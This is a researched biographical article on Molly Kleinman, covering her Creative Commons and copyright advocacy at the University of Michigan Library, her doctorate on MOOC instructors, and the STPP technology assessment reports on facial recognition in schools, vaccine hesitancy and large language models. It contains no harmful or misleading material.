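# Molly Kleinman: from library copyright work to the University of Michigan's Science, Technology, and Public Policy program

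## Education and copyright work at the University of Michigan Library, to 2011

Molly Kleinman is managing director of the Science, Technology, and Public Policy program (STPP), a research, teaching and policy engagement center at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. Her official STPP biography, *Molly Kleinman*, lists a BA in English and gender studies from Bryn Mawr College, an MS in information from Michigan and a Michigan PhD in higher education policy. She finished the master's in 2007 and the doctorate in 2018, according to the Ford School's *The Last Word* (2023). She was special assistant to the dean of libraries from 2009 to 2011, joined STPP in 2018 and became its managing director in 2021.

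Kleinman came to copyright through publishing. After leaving Bryn Mawr in 2001, she worked at the Wendy Weil Agency, a literary agency in Manhattan, where she assisted with contract negotiations, managed requests for permission and reprint rights, and developed new contracts for digital and audio permissions. Picture research at the New York Public Library for a friend's theatre piece helped lead her to library school, according to *Spotlight*, a staff profile in the university's newspaper, The University Record. The profile gives 2006 as the start of her library post, which is before the date of her master's degree. In February 2009 she said her office had offered copyright and publishing support for two and a half years, which dates the start of that service, though not her own appointment, to 2006.

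### The law and the licenses

In *Open Educational Resources, Copyright, and CC Licenses*, Butler lists the exclusive rights that the US statute gives a copyright owner: to reproduce a work, distribute it, adapt it, and perform or display it publicly. Fair use allows others to do some of these things without the owner's permission. Courts judge it case by case on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount used, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor, teaching and comment tend to support a claim of fair use, while commercial gain tends to weaken it. No single factor is decisive, so it can be unclear whether a use is fair even after careful analysis of all four.

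A Creative Commons license spares the user most of that work. It is a standard public license that lets anyone reuse a work on stated conditions while the copyright holder keeps the copyright. Creative Commons, a nonprofit founded in 2001, launched the first set in December 2002, according to Campus Technology's *Academic Digital Rights* (2003). Every license in the main series requires attribution, meaning credit to the creator, who can add other conditions, such as a bar on commercial use or on adaptations. CC BY requires only attribution, and CC BY-NC also bars commercial use. Such licenses are also used in open access, which means publishing scholarly work so that anyone can read it online without paying, because they specify what readers may do with a text besides read it.

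### Advice from a librarian

"People always ask if I'm an attorney," Kleinman, who was not one, said in a February 2009 interview published as Creative Commons' *University of Michigan Library*. She accepted that legal advice requires a law degree but held that many copyright questions don't, and she thought a librarian had an advantage in explaining a confusing subject in ordinary language. The library made the same distinction when it advertised for a copyright specialist in May 2010. The notice, University of Michigan Library's *Copyright Specialist* (2010), specified that the position "does not provide legal advice" and listed a law degree as desirable but not required.

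Most of Kleinman's job was giving workshops and one-to-one consultations for faculty, students, staff and other librarians. She described her clients as both users and creators of copyrighted work, as almost everyone at a university is. The typical question about using other people's work came from a teacher who wanted to share materials with students. Kleinman advised creators on author rights. Academic publishers often ask scholars to sign over the copyright in an article, and scholars who do so may later need permission to post or reuse it, so they benefit from knowing before they sign which rights they can keep. She also supported Deep Blue, the university's online repository for its scholars' work, and the library's Scholarly Publishing Office.

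Kleinman told The University Record that some people were surprised to learn that a snapshot on the internet had a copyright at all, while others had wrongly learned from the record and publishing industries that any use of a copyrighted work is illegal. In May 2007, the library began a campaign on authors' rights and fair use that addressed both misconceptions. As part of the campaign, Kleinman redesigned the university's copyright website, which she then managed. She also wrote *A Few Things Every Instruction Librarian Should Know About Copyright* (Kleinman, 2008), a short guide for librarians who teach classes.

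In August 2008 she began turning her workshop material into how-to guides on her own website. Creative Commons (2008) welcomed the first, on attribution, saying that most people who get credits wrong do so for lack of guidance. The guide gave an "ideal" credit for a song, with the title, artist, license and copyright notice, and a "realistic" one for a photograph, with only the photographer's user name and the license. A third example showed how to credit the source of an adaptation. Helm's (2025) handout *Creative Commons*, on a Dickinson College website, reprints all three examples and credits Kleinman's post as its source.

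### One photograph, three routes

Kleinman's 2009 interview includes an example of how the advice worked in practice, in which a professor has found a photograph online and wants to use it.

Asking permission means finding the copyright owner, who may be unknown or may not answer, and possibly paying a fee. Kleinman recalled one faculty member who had expected to spend the next six months tracking down permissions.

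A patron who wants to use a photograph can judge whether the use is fair. Suppose she wants it for a lecture slide. The teaching purpose helps her case, but the photograph is a creative work and she needs all of it, which weighs against her. The market effect is probably small, unless the photographer makes a living selling pictures to teachers. Most people would call that a reasonable case for fair use. If she wants the same picture for the cover of a book for sale, the purpose and market effect are much less favorable. Kleinman would take a patron through this reasoning to an uncertain conclusion, which she called a "best-guess fair use determination".

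The professor can also replace the picture with one from Flickr, the photo-sharing site, where she can search for images that their owners have already licensed and use one under its license terms. Kleinman said that some consultations ended abruptly at this point because the professor wanted to be left alone to browse.

The last route is quick because it lets the patron use any suitable work instead of a particular one. That helps someone who needs a picture of a heron, but not an art historian writing about a particular photograph. Kleinman seems to have recognized this, since she kept the fair use exercise for patrons who arrived with a specific work in mind.

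### The article of November 2008

Kleinman's *The beauty of Some Rights Reserved* (2008) made the general argument in *College & Research Libraries News*, a magazine for academic librarians. Its opening passage, which McKiernan (2008) circulated to a mailing list for information scientists, described music companies suing fans and publishers suing librarians. Kleinman did not deny that some infringement happened on campuses, but she thought the lawsuits and awareness campaigns did more harm by frightening scholars away from building on earlier work, which copyright law exists to encourage. Her examples were a professor who had to leave necessary illustrations out of a book because the publisher feared a suit, and a digitization project that failed to win approval because nobody could be sure of the materials' copyright status. Librarians would recognize these stories, which make the effect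 plausible but do not measure it.

She said that changes in the law had made things worse. Copyright once lasted 14 years, with an option to renew for 14 more, and now lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Since 1978 it has also applied automatically once someone fixes a work in tangible form, so even lecture notes and doodles have it. (This slightly simplifies the history, since published works still needed a copyright notice until 1989.) Long terms and automatic protection together produce orphan works, which are still under copyright but whose owners nobody can locate. An academic who wants a few pictures for a class may then be afraid to use them without permission and unable to find anyone to ask.

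She proposed Creative Commons as the remedy and showed that there was already plenty to use: more than 60 million licensed photographs on Flickr, nearly 10,000 sound clips and remixes on the music site ccMixter, and materials from 1,800 courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The rest of the article was about how to teach the subject on a campus.

Open Access News' *CC in academic settings* (2008) reproduced a passage in which Kleinman wrote that when someone asks whether they may use a Creative Commons-licensed photograph or article in a class, article or website, the answer is "always 'Yes'". That goes too far, because a license may forbid adaptations or commercial use. Kleinman had herself published a guide that August on telling commercial uses from noncommercial ones.

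Duke University Libraries' *Creative Commons and credit* (2008) praised the article and pointed to an advantage it had not stressed. US law, unlike that of most countries, gives only a small group of visual artists the right to have their names on their work. The Duke post described a professor whose publisher had reprinted his entire out-of-print book inside a larger work, under another author's name. He had transferred his copyright and had no recourse. A license that requires attribution gives authors a right to credit that the statute does not. Kleinman made the same point in her interview three months later, calling it a selling point with scholars, who expect little money from their writing and need the credit for jobs and tenure. Such a license is available only to authors who still hold the copyright or who licensed the work before transferring it, which is another reason to advise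 authors on their rights.

### The library licenses its own work

In October 2008 the library put a CC BY-NC license on everything its staff had created for which the university held the copyright, including bibliographies, research guides, lesson plans and technology tutorials. Paul Courant, the University Librarian, said in the library's *MLibrary and Creative Commons Licenses* (2008) that the licensing served the library's commitment to the public good.

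Kleinman explained the reasons more fully. The main one was consistency. The library already promoted open access and had digitized public domain books, so opening its own guides was the logical next step. A license would also give permission in advance to people who wanted to reuse library material. Their requests came in regularly, often to people who had no idea what to do with them, and were passed around until somebody said yes. She also cited as an inspiration Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, which had released its educational resources under CC BY, which, unlike the library's license, allows commercial use. The announcement does not name Kleinman, and the public record does not show who proposed the license or what part she had in choosing the stricter version.

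By February 2009, Kleinman knew of two cases of reuse. A liberal arts college was building a website of copyright and publishing resources based on Michigan's, and a scholar planned to print screenshots of the library's digital collections in a paper. She thought the screenshots were probably fair use, but publishers sometimes want permission anyway, and the scholar could now point to the license.

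The scholar's case also shows a problem with noncommercial licenses. Many journals belong to companies that sell them, and such a company might well doubt that CC BY-NC covers a paper it publishes. Kleinman did not name the publisher, so it is unclear whether this problem arose. Critics were raising the general objection at the time. A reader of the Duke post called the noncommercial license "severely flawed", arguing that nobody had managed to clearly separate commercial from noncommercial use. Creative Commons' own attorney, Virginia Rutledge, partly agreed. In a talk to librarians that November, she said the test depended on whether the user intended to gain commercial advantage or private payment, and added that no single definition existed, according to notes in Digital Eccentric's *creative commons non-commercial use session at dlf* (2008).

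Kleinman had used examples to distinguish noncommercial from commercial use. In the pairs that Creative Commons' *Community generated HowTos* (2008) quotes from her second guide, using a photograph on a personal website without advertisements is noncommercial, but using it on a site with advertisements is commercial. Similarly, using an illustration on a birthday invitation is noncommercial, but using one on an invitation to a charity auction is commercial. The auction is debatable on Rutledge's test, since the money goes to a charity and nobody profits personally. Examples like these gave workshop audiences something safe to follow, but they implied more certainty than the license offers. Creative Commons (2009) thought the matter unsettled enough to publish a research report on what "noncommercial" means.

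The library dropped the noncommercial restriction and moved to CC BY in October 2010, according to Creative Commons' *Case Studies/University of Michigan Library*. Melissa Levine, its lead copyright officer, explained in The University Record's *U-M Library adopts new Creative Commons license* that some people had read "noncommercial" as "anti-commerce", and that the library expected its materials to be used more broadly without the term. She cited no particular reuse that the old terms had blocked, so her explanation supports the objection more by showing how people saw the restriction than by documenting harm. Mike Linksvayer, a vice president of Creative Commons, believed Michigan was the first major research library to adopt CC BY, according to Creative Commons' *University of Michigan Library enables broader sharing and reuse* (2010). Of four University of California libraries listed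 in *Share the wealth*, an article on licensing library teaching materials, three used noncommercial terms and only Santa Cruz used plain attribution.

The University of Michigan Library still licenses what its staff write for its website under CC BY. Its *Copyright Policy* makes exceptions for staff profile photographs, pictures in which students or employees are easily identifiable, and material whose copyright the university does not hold.

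### Whether licenses weaken fair use

Some defenders of fair use worry about this kind of success, because fair use depends partly on people's willingness to rely on it. If librarians answer every question with a licensed substitute, their patrons may conclude that they always need a license, and publishers will find it easier to insist on one. The screenshots are a small example. Kleinman thought the use was probably fair, but it was easiest for the scholar to show a permission instead of claiming fair use.

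Asked how librarians balance the licenses with fair use, Kleinman answered that the licenses grant permissions "above and beyond" fair use rights, which everyone already has and which are broader than most people realize. She said she always made a point of explaining this. She also said that many librarians had been scared into reading fair use narrowly and passed that caution on to their patrons. "If we don't fight for a robust fair use exception we will lose it," she said.

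Kleinman was right that, legally, a Creative Commons license takes nothing away from fair use. A teacher who could fairly show a photograph without a license can still do so if it has one. But relying on licensed material could let people's skill at judging fair use lapse, because they can use it without four-factor analyses or risk assessments, which Kleinman said was one of the things she loved about it. She guarded against this by teaching both and by working through fair use whenever a patron needed a particular work. Her answer to the concern still depends on what people did after the workshop, and the public record does not show whether her patrons went on to claim fair use more often.

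### Special assistant to the dean of libraries

Part of Kleinman's work was explaining the library's larger projects to outsiders, and in the 2009 interview she discussed two of them. The Espresso Book Machine printed and bound a paperback in under ten minutes. Michigan was the first university library to install one, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M at forefront of new era in publishing* (2008). Kleinman described it as still a sort of proof of concept, most useful for obscure books long out of print. The other project was HathiTrust, a shared digital repository launched by a group of Midwestern university libraries and the University of California libraries. At first it held mainly books that Google had scanned, but Kleinman said it differed from Google's own service because its purpose was long-term preservation. She also explained a related project to identify which books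 published in the United States between 1923 and 1963 had fallen into the public domain, which staff had to research book by book. The sources show her explaining these projects but do not mention any larger role in them.

Meanwhile, the library was enlarging its copyright staff. In January 2009, Bonn's *Position available at University of Michigan Library* (2009) advertised for a lead copyright officer who would report directly to Courant. Levine later held that post. Kleinman was still copyright specialist in February, but by November she was special assistant to Courant, whose title was now dean of libraries. She stayed in that post until 2011, though the public record does not describe her day-to-day work for him. In December 2009, Courant said that technological change had put libraries and scholarly publishing in "tremendous upheaval" (University of Michigan, *Bonn appointed U-M associate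 librarian for publishing*, 2009).

In *Commoner Letter #4* (Kleinman, 2009), written that November for Creative Commons' annual fundraising campaign, Kleinman signed with her new title but still described herself as an academic librarian and copyright specialist who taught people their rights as creators and users. The letter's language is stronger than the interview's. She called the copyright system "madly out-of-whack" and accused "Big Content" of waging a propaganda campaign to persuade the public that every unpaid, unauthorized use is illegal. She wrote that professors were afraid to share material with their students and that parents were afraid to let children post homemade videos.

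Kleinman made a new argument about money in education, pointing out that schools and universities faced falling budgets and rising costs while much good teaching material was behind paywalls or in print. She singled out ccLearn, the branch of Creative Commons that worked on openly licensed teaching resources, and called the wider access such resources provide crucial to a good educational system. She gave money and asked readers to do the same, but she counted her teaching among her greatest contributions, because each professor or librarian who learned about the licenses might later use one for their own work.

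## Educational technology, a doctorate on online courses, and the move to STPP, 2011–2018

While she was the library's copyright specialist, Kleinman told The University Record that she hoped to direct a library one day, but she went into higher education policy instead. Between leaving the dean's office in 2011 and joining STPP in 2018, she earned a certificate from STPP and then a doctorate from Michigan's Center for the Study of Higher and Postsecondary Education. Her dissertation was about the people who teach massive open online courses (MOOCs).

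### Her work between 2011 and 2018

The public record does not identify any job Kleinman held in these years. In her Ford School interview, she said that in 2016 she was working full time while finishing her PhD, but she did not say where or what the job was.

According to her official biography from the Science, Technology, and Public Policy (STPP) program, Kleinman has over 15 years of experience in several areas of higher education. The main subjects of that work include educational technology, technology policy, and intellectual property. Her known posts at the library and STPP add up to less than 15 years, so the figure probably includes some of the time between them, and it may count doctoral study as well as paid work.

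Kleinman's biography does not specify what she did in educational technology, a broad term that can cover running course websites, training lecturers, buying software or doing research. The Science, Technology, and Public Policy program's *People* page lists "faculty experiences with technology" among the subjects she studies, which is close to a description of her dissertation. The biography may therefore be referring partly to her dissertation, and the term "educational technology" alone does not establish that she had a job in the field.

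### How Michigan came to make MOOCs

Stanford University launched the first major MOOC, an introduction to artificial intelligence, in 2011, according to the student newspaper The Michigan Daily. Websites that host such courses for universities soon followed. In 2012 Michigan was one of the first four universities to partner with one of them, Coursera, and in fall 2015 it added another, edX.

The "open" in the name means that anyone may enroll. Enrolling does not by itself give a learner permission to copy or adapt the lectures, though the Creative Commons licenses that Kleinman had promoted at the library can grant that permission.

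At first, Michigan's professors mostly made MOOCs by themselves in their spare time. Charles Severance of the School of Information, who taught one of the university's first, on the history of the internet, told The Michigan Daily that he bought a camera, put it on his computer and started talking. A course could take a weekend to make. In 2013, Caren Stalburg, a professor at the medical school, launched a course on teaching in the health professions that attracted nearly 25,000 enrollees, according to the University of Michigan's *Innovation Insights*.

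In 2014 the university set up a central unit, the Digital Education and Innovation Lab. The lab builds Michigan's MOOCs, according to the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan's *The Future of Learning*. Campus Technology's *U Michigan Adds Office of Digital Ed and Innovation* (2014) reported that September that the lab was part of a new Office of Digital Education and Innovation, meant to bring together work then spread across the university. The office also had two other labs and a venture fund, according to IMS Global's *James DeVaney*, a profile of the administrator who ran it. The office later became the Office of Academic Innovation.

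By 2017 a professor who wanted to make a MOOC had to submit a proposal to their own school and then to a university committee. If both approved, a team from the office helped design the course and film it in a studio. This usually took three to six months. Severance liked the result but noted that the process took much longer than it used to. DeVaney told The Michigan Daily that the university had produced over 100 MOOCs, which had reached more than 5.6 million people.

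Rachel Niemer, who directed the university's Gameful Learning Lab, made a MOOC on gameful learning with Professor Barry Fishman. She wanted to teach the course by the method it described, but found this hard even with professional help, because the hosting platforms are built for one kind of delivery and have what she called "an implicit pedagogy". Fishman had worried at the start about how much time the project would take, but Niemer said he liked the process more than he had expected.

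DeVaney gave a similar account of faculty opinion in general. He said professors most often reported that a MOOC took more effort than they had expected, that it changed how they would teach on campus, and that they wanted to make another. He was well placed to hear from them, but he also ran the program and gave the newspaper no figures, so finding out what instructors thought would take a study by someone else.

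By 2017, James Hilton, the vice provost over this office, was also dean of libraries, the position Courant had held when Kleinman was his special assistant. No source shows that Kleinman worked in the office, so this connection does not establish that she moved from the library into digital education.

### The dissertation and a comparable study

Kleinman's 2018 doctoral dissertation is titled "Teaching at Scale: Instructor Experiences with Massive Open Online Courses (MOOCs)". The public catalog record at ProQuest, a database that sells dissertations, gives the title, author, university and year, but no abstract. Searches found no free copy in Deep Blue, the university repository that Kleinman had supported as a librarian, although one may exist. Without the full text, readers cannot tell what her exact research question, sample, method and findings were, who served on her committee, or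 whether the instructors she studied were at Michigan.

The title shows that she chose a neglected subject. In 2016, Veletsianos and Shepherdson reviewed 183 studies of MOOCs and found that only 8.2 percent, or about 15, dealt mainly with instructors and teaching. Most of the research was about how many learners finished, how much they learned and how engaged they were. *Teaching Massive, Open, Online, Courses (MOOCs)* (Lowenthal, Snelson and Perkins, 2018) cited that review as a reason for studying instructors. It came out in July 2018, the year Kleinman finished her doctorate. Its results suggest what questions such research could answer, but they are not evidence of what she found.

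The three researchers, all at Boise State University, sent a short survey to 767 people who had taught on Coursera or edX, and 186 (24.3 percent) completed it. They then interviewed 15 instructors, including some who would teach another MOOC and some who would not. Michigan worked with both platforms, so its professors could have been among the people surveyed.

The survey let respondents select any number of listed reasons for teaching a MOOC. The most common were interest in the format (73.1 percent), a wish to share knowledge they were passionate about (69.9 percent), and commitment to open education (62.9 percent). Far fewer chose advertising (22.6 percent), pressure from their department or institution (21.5 percent), a financial incentive (10.2 percent), or time off from other teaching (7.5 percent).

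These percentages measure how common each motive was, not how much it mattered, since respondents could tick a motive whether it was a passing interest or a lifelong commitment. People also tend to prefer describing themselves as curious and generous rather than short of money. Lowenthal and colleagues suggested that the low figure for pay may partly reflect how little pay was available. One instructor they interviewed estimated the work at about one and a half normal courses, for perhaps one summer month's salary. Another had small grants and a great deal of technical support, and called the support critical. A central unit like Michigan's could provide that support, but production would take longer, as Severance described.

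When they taught their first MOOC, 45.7 percent of the respondents had no experience of teaching online and 9.7 percent had a little. Most were still satisfied with the experience. The majority thought their own MOOC provided a high-quality learning experience, but they were less confident about MOOCs in general, which they thought might not be as good as face-to-face courses. Some of that difference may be pride in their own courses. The sample may also lean toward enthusiasts, because three quarters of the people invited did not respond, and instructors who had a bad experience may have been less willing to take the survey.

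Smaller studies that Lowenthal and colleagues summarized had found more strain. In 2015 Haavind and Sistek-Chandler interviewed eight instructors, who struggled to give personal feedback to so many learners and felt more like the commander of a ship than like teachers. One described being stalked by a student who lived in the same city. In 2016 Zheng and three colleagues interviewed 14 instructors, whose difficulties included critical students, the time the course took and a lack of support. These samples are too small to show how common such problems were, but interviews can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a survey.

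An instructor's experience also depends on the kind of MOOC. In an xMOOC, a common type, the instructor is central and teaches mostly through videos and other set content. In a cMOOC, learners build knowledge together through blogs and social media, and the instructor is more of a fellow learner. A finding about one type may not apply to the other, which is another reason not to use someone else's results to fill the gap in the record of Kleinman's dissertation.

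### STPP and its certificate

Kleinman was a student at STPP before she worked there. She received its graduate certificate in 2014, four years before her doctorate.

STPP dates from 2006, according to a job notice, Florida State University's *Research Analyst @ The Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program*. The program's page, the Ford School of Public Policy's *Science, Technology, and Public Policy program*, names Shobita Parthasarathy as director but does not name a founder. The program studies questions that arise where science and technology meet policy and society, including how governments should regulate a new technology, whose expertise counts when they decide, and who gains or loses from the decision.

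Few of these questions belong to one discipline, and the program's faculty come from many. The core faculty listed on the Ford School's page include a historian of policy knowledge, a social psychologist who studies beliefs about climate change, and a specialist in operations research who works on autonomous vehicles. STPP also has 50 faculty affiliates from 16 programs across the university, according to the program. These lists are more recent than Kleinman's time as a student, when the membership may have been different.

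The research analyst notice gives the best indication of what STPP teaches. The analyst was to survey graduate programs in which scientists and engineers study the ethics, politics, and social effects of their work, then compare three or four closely. STPP was to be one of the cases, so it evidently considers itself such a program. A chemist, for instance, might learn how regulators weigh evidence about a new compound and why people living near a factory might distrust them.

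The certificate must also have been open to people outside science and engineering, though, since Kleinman's degrees were in English and gender studies, and in information. The public record does not show which courses she took for it.

Another notice, Florida State University's *Education Program Manager @ The Science, Technology, and Public Policy Program*, shows that the program planned to expand its teaching to undergraduates, postdoctoral fellows, working professionals and community organizers. It describes them as new audiences, which suggests that STPP had until then mainly taught graduate students like Kleinman.

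### Her first job at STPP

Kleinman joined the STPP staff in 2018, the year she completed her doctorate. Her title at the time is uncertain. The nearest evidence is *Library Vote*, a 2020 Ann Arbor Observer article about a local election, which called her a "U-M policy science program manager". That may be a loose version of "program manager" at STPP, and she may have had the same title from the start, but the article doesn't confirm either.

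## Technology assessment reports with Shobita Parthasarathy, from 2020

At STPP, Kleinman began writing about technologies that were not yet widespread. She co-authored all four reports that the program's Technology Assessment Project has published since 2020. They cover facial recognition in schools, vaccine hesitancy, large language models and advanced nuclear reactors.

Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, directs both STPP and the project. She studies the political economy of innovation, with a focus on equity, and the politics of expertise, including whose knowledge governments accept as evidence when making policy. Her two books compare how different countries handled genetic testing for breast cancer and patents on life forms. According to the author notes in *The Reactor Around the Corner* (Lewis, Sibley and colleagues, 2025), she conceived the method that all four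 reports use.

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely social, economic and political effects, meant to inform policy. A subcommittee of the US Congress introduced the term in 1965, at a time of public alarm about chemical pollution. Assessing a new technology is difficult because it has had few effects to study, but by the time it has had many, people may depend on it too much to change it.

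### The analogical case study

The project studies older technologies to anticipate the effects of new ones. In *Cameras in the Classroom*, the first of the reports, Galligan, Rosenfeld and colleagues reject the common argument that innovation moves too fast and too unpredictably for regulators. They argue that technologies tend to reflect the societies that produce them, and that past controversies show which groups a new technology may hurt and which remedies might work.

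The team began with older technologies. Some did similar things to facial recognition, such as closed-circuit television (CCTV) and predictive policing, which uses crime data to decide where to send patrols. Others seemed to raise similar moral problems, such as biobanks, which store people's tissue samples and medical data for research. The researchers read about how each one developed, how it affected people and how governments regulated it. This reading suggested further cases, including the breathalyzer, which needs maintenance to stay accurate and often doesn't get it. They then went back over the histories, looked into effects they had not expected, and compared all the cases to find common patterns. Their broad definition of "technology" included police officers stationed in schools and a court decision about who owns a patient's cells.

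CCTV in British secondary schools was one case that led to a recommendation. Schools installed the cameras for security, but nobody watched the screens constantly, so the cameras seldom stopped a crime in progress, and some crime moved out of view. Staff also used the footage to catch students skipping class or smoking. Students said they avoided places with cameras, and that how they dressed seemed to affect how likely they were to get into trouble.

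Facial recognition also puts a network of cameras around a school in the name of security, so the authors expected the same "mission creep", on a larger scale because software can follow every student automatically. Their eleventh recommendation is therefore that schools should not use facial recognition to police student behavior. Any school that does so anyway should require much higher accuracy than for identifying visitors, and give families an easy way to appeal. The fifteenth recommendation is for a trial period that includes checking whether crime has shifted off campus, a problem similar to the one with the British cameras.

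The analogy is good evidence that administrators will be tempted to extend a system's use, but weaker evidence of how far they will go, since a district could buy a system that only looks for a few barred people. How the team picked its cases is a more general problem. It chose some because they seemed to raise the same moral issues as facial recognition, so finding those issues is not surprising. The summaries of the report's 11 cases are almost entirely about harms and failings. Including surveillance technologies that people had feared needlessly would have been a harder test of the method.

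### Facial recognition in schools

A facial recognition system finds a face in a camera image, measures its features, turns them into a string of numbers and looks for a match in a database. It can make a false match or miss a true one, and in a given system, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

*Cameras in the Classroom*, published in August 2020, predicted that facial recognition would worsen racism, normalize surveillance, narrow the idea of an acceptable student, turn children's data into a commodity and build inaccuracy into school life.

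The argument about racism concerns both the software and the people who use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that error rates varied with age, gender and race. Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be falsely identified. When New York police could stop and search anyone they found suspicious, Black and Latino people were about 49 percent of the city's population but 84 percent of those stopped, according to a 1999 state report. Officers arrested a smaller share of the Black and Latino people they stopped than of the white people, which suggests that they needed less reason to stop Black and Latino people.

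Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, works badly for people with damaged fingerprints, such as manual laborers and leprosy patients, some of whom have lost access to food rations as a result. Similarly, a student whom a school's cameras fail to recognize might be marked absent while sitting in class or be unable to pay for lunch.

Better software would fix some of this, but the authors argued that perfect accuracy could make the technology even more damaging, because the school could then reliably track everyone. Their objection differs from the more common complaint that facial recognition makes mistakes.

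The argument for the technology begins with school shootings. Guards cannot watch every camera, but software can compare each face at the door with a list of students and staff, or with a watchlist, and keep out someone who should not be there. Parents might reasonably accept some loss of privacy for even a small chance of preventing an attack.

Galligan and colleagues answered that the benefit was unproven, while the systems would harm students every day. Shootings are so rare that a school can hardly tell whether its system would stop one, and a hat or mask can defeat the cameras. Years of research on metal detectors had produced no conclusive evidence that they made schools safer, and students in schools with them felt less safe, even after researchers controlled for the level of violence. False alarms would also bring more children, especially Black and brown children, into confrontations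 with security staff or police.

New York's later review of the technology strengthens this answer. It cited research, reported by News 12, that found 70 percent of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current students. A system that admits enrolled students would have let them in unless someone had already put them on a watchlist. The technology could still help keep out former students and strangers, and a ban gives up that smaller benefit.

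The authors strongly recommended a ban in schools, but they also made 15 numbered recommendations for governments and schools that might go ahead anyway. One is a national moratorium, which the authors expected to last five years, while an expert committee designs regulations. Schools would delete student data at least once a year, employ someone to maintain the system and sign a first contract that covers only the trial period. These recommendations are practical because a district that rejects a ban may still accept limits, but they also give that district a plan for doing what the authors oppose.

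### What New York did

New York State has since banned facial recognition in schools, though the timing does not suggest that the Michigan report started the process. Foss's *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (2023) reported that the dispute began in the Lockport district, which installed a security system with 300 cameras. Both houses of the legislature had passed a temporary ban on biometric technology in schools by July 22, 2020, before *Cameras in the Classroom* appeared. The ban took effect that December, despite objections from the New York School Boards Association, according to the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023).

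The temporary ban may not have kept the equipment out of schools. In *NY is Ignoring the Ban on Facial Recognition in Schools*, written for the New York Civil Liberties Union, Miguel and Schwarz counted at least 16 grant proposals that a state board had approved within two years for products from one surveillance company, including systems with facial recognition features. The union had campaigned for the law and sued over Lockport.

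The law also required the state's Office of Information Technology Services to study the subject. The office published its review in August 2023, and on September 27 the education commissioner, Betty Rosa, ordered schools not to buy or use facial recognition unless a later order allows it. In her order (New York State Education Department, 2023), she cited the risk of more false matches for several groups, including people of color and children, and the possibility that schools would use the technology without parents' consent. Rosa also found little information about real cases where it had helped prevent violence. She let schools decide whether to use other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers, once they had considered privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views.

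The New York review cited the Michigan report, including its findings on CCTV, according to the University of Michigan Technology Assessment Project's *Facial Recognition in Schools*. The citation shows that state officials used the report, but not how much it influenced them. The law, as published by the New York State Senate, also required the office to consult other interested parties and called for representatives from law enforcement and the state's public universities. The project's page wrongly credits the 2023 ban to the legislature, when the commissioner imposed it.

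Before the Michigan report came out, French and Swedish authorities had ruled against school trials of facial recognition under the European Union's data protection law, partly because schools could achieve the same goals less intrusively. The project's list of press coverage includes a Michigan Public story about facial recognition arriving in some Michigan schools.

### Vaccine hesitancy

The second report, *In Communities We Trust* (Wang, Rodriguez Morales and colleagues, 2021), applied the method to a problem already under way by examining why people might refuse a COVID-19 vaccine. At the time, experts estimated that at least 80 percent of the world's population needed resistance to the virus, while 71 percent of US adults said they were willing to get vaccinated.

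The authors traced hesitancy to mistrust of institutions, which they thought was often justified. Their cases included the approval of the painkiller Vioxx, which they blamed on a cozy relationship between industry and regulators, and the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, where officials relied on technical experts and excluded what residents knew. They also described the forced sterilization laws that 33 US states enacted in the early 20th century. Such histories explain why someone might distrust a vaccination campaign, but they don't show how many refusals come from that distrust rather than from other causes, such as fear of side effects.

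If mistrust is the cause, giving people more facts will not be enough. Wang and colleagues recommended that health officials work through schools, houses of worship and sports leagues that people already trusted, and speak openly about the vaccine's risks. They wanted governments to fund local discussions instead of national education campaigns. They also recommended longer-term changes, such as requiring doctors to report adverse events and giving community members seats on vaccine advisory committees.

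### Large language models before ChatGPT

*What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues, 2022) examined large language models, machine learning systems that learn patterns from very large amounts of text to process and produce language. The report appeared in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people knew nothing about the technology. It predicted six broad effects.

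| Predicted effect | A historical case behind it | What the authors expected |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental injustice | US highway building in the 1960s, which displaced over 30,000 Black and immigrant families a year | Companies would put data centers on cheap land, displacing poor residents or straining their water and power supplies |
| A thirst for data | Google's collection of homeless people's photographs without complete informed consent | Developers might use unethical methods to make their training text more diverse |
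| Normalization | Early carmakers, who promoted the automobile to skeptical farmers as a power source | Developers would stress the models' flexibility and quickly build them into existing systems |
| Greater inequality | The spirometer, a lung-testing device that assumes Black people have lower lung function | Models would repeat old biases while appearing objective |
| Changes to labor and expertise | Genetic counselors, who kept the harder cases after consumer DNA tests arrived | Models would take mundane tasks and leave people with harder or more damaging ones |
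| Social fragmentation | Turnitin, a plagiarism detector, and the services that help students evade it | Checks on authorship would lead to new ways around them and spread suspicion |

A separate chapter applied these ideas to scientific research. Academic publishers own most research papers, so the authors expected the publishers to build their own models and charge prices that most people could not afford. Researchers who wanted an open alternative would need help from government funders.

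The report's recommendations are for policymakers, developers and the scientific community, with those for developers written as a code of conduct. They are based on the argument that governments should assess and oversee the technology while it is still new enough to change. According to the report, researchers would also need standard ways to check and cite what models produce, so that others could replicate the results.

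Some of these predictions could be checked within a year, after ChatGPT came out. The prediction about normalization has held up well. By 2026, chatbots were a mass consumer product, and companies had built language models into search engines and office software. The predicted contest over authorship also began, as schools tried software to detect AI writing and students found ways around it.

The authors wrongly thought the models were unlikely to translate as well as intended, even to and from English and Chinese, because developers trained them mostly on text in those two languages. Current models translate well between many languages. They still do worse in languages with little written text, so the shortage of data mattered, but much less than the authors expected.

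Their forecast about work is harder to judge. Okerlund and colleagues expected models to eliminate some technology jobs, such as moderating content on social media, and to change many others by taking over the mundane parts. Social media companies have automated much of their moderation but still employed human moderators in 2025. Programming fits the second half of the forecast better, since by 2026 models were writing much of the code at leading AI companies while people directed and checked the work. But the models had also moved well beyond mundane tasks, which makes the example of the genetic counselors less reassuring. Economists disagreed in 2025 about whether AI was already reducing the hiring of young workers. The forecast has no dates or numbers, and it allows for both job losses and changed jobs, so few outcomes could refute it.

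### Advanced nuclear reactors

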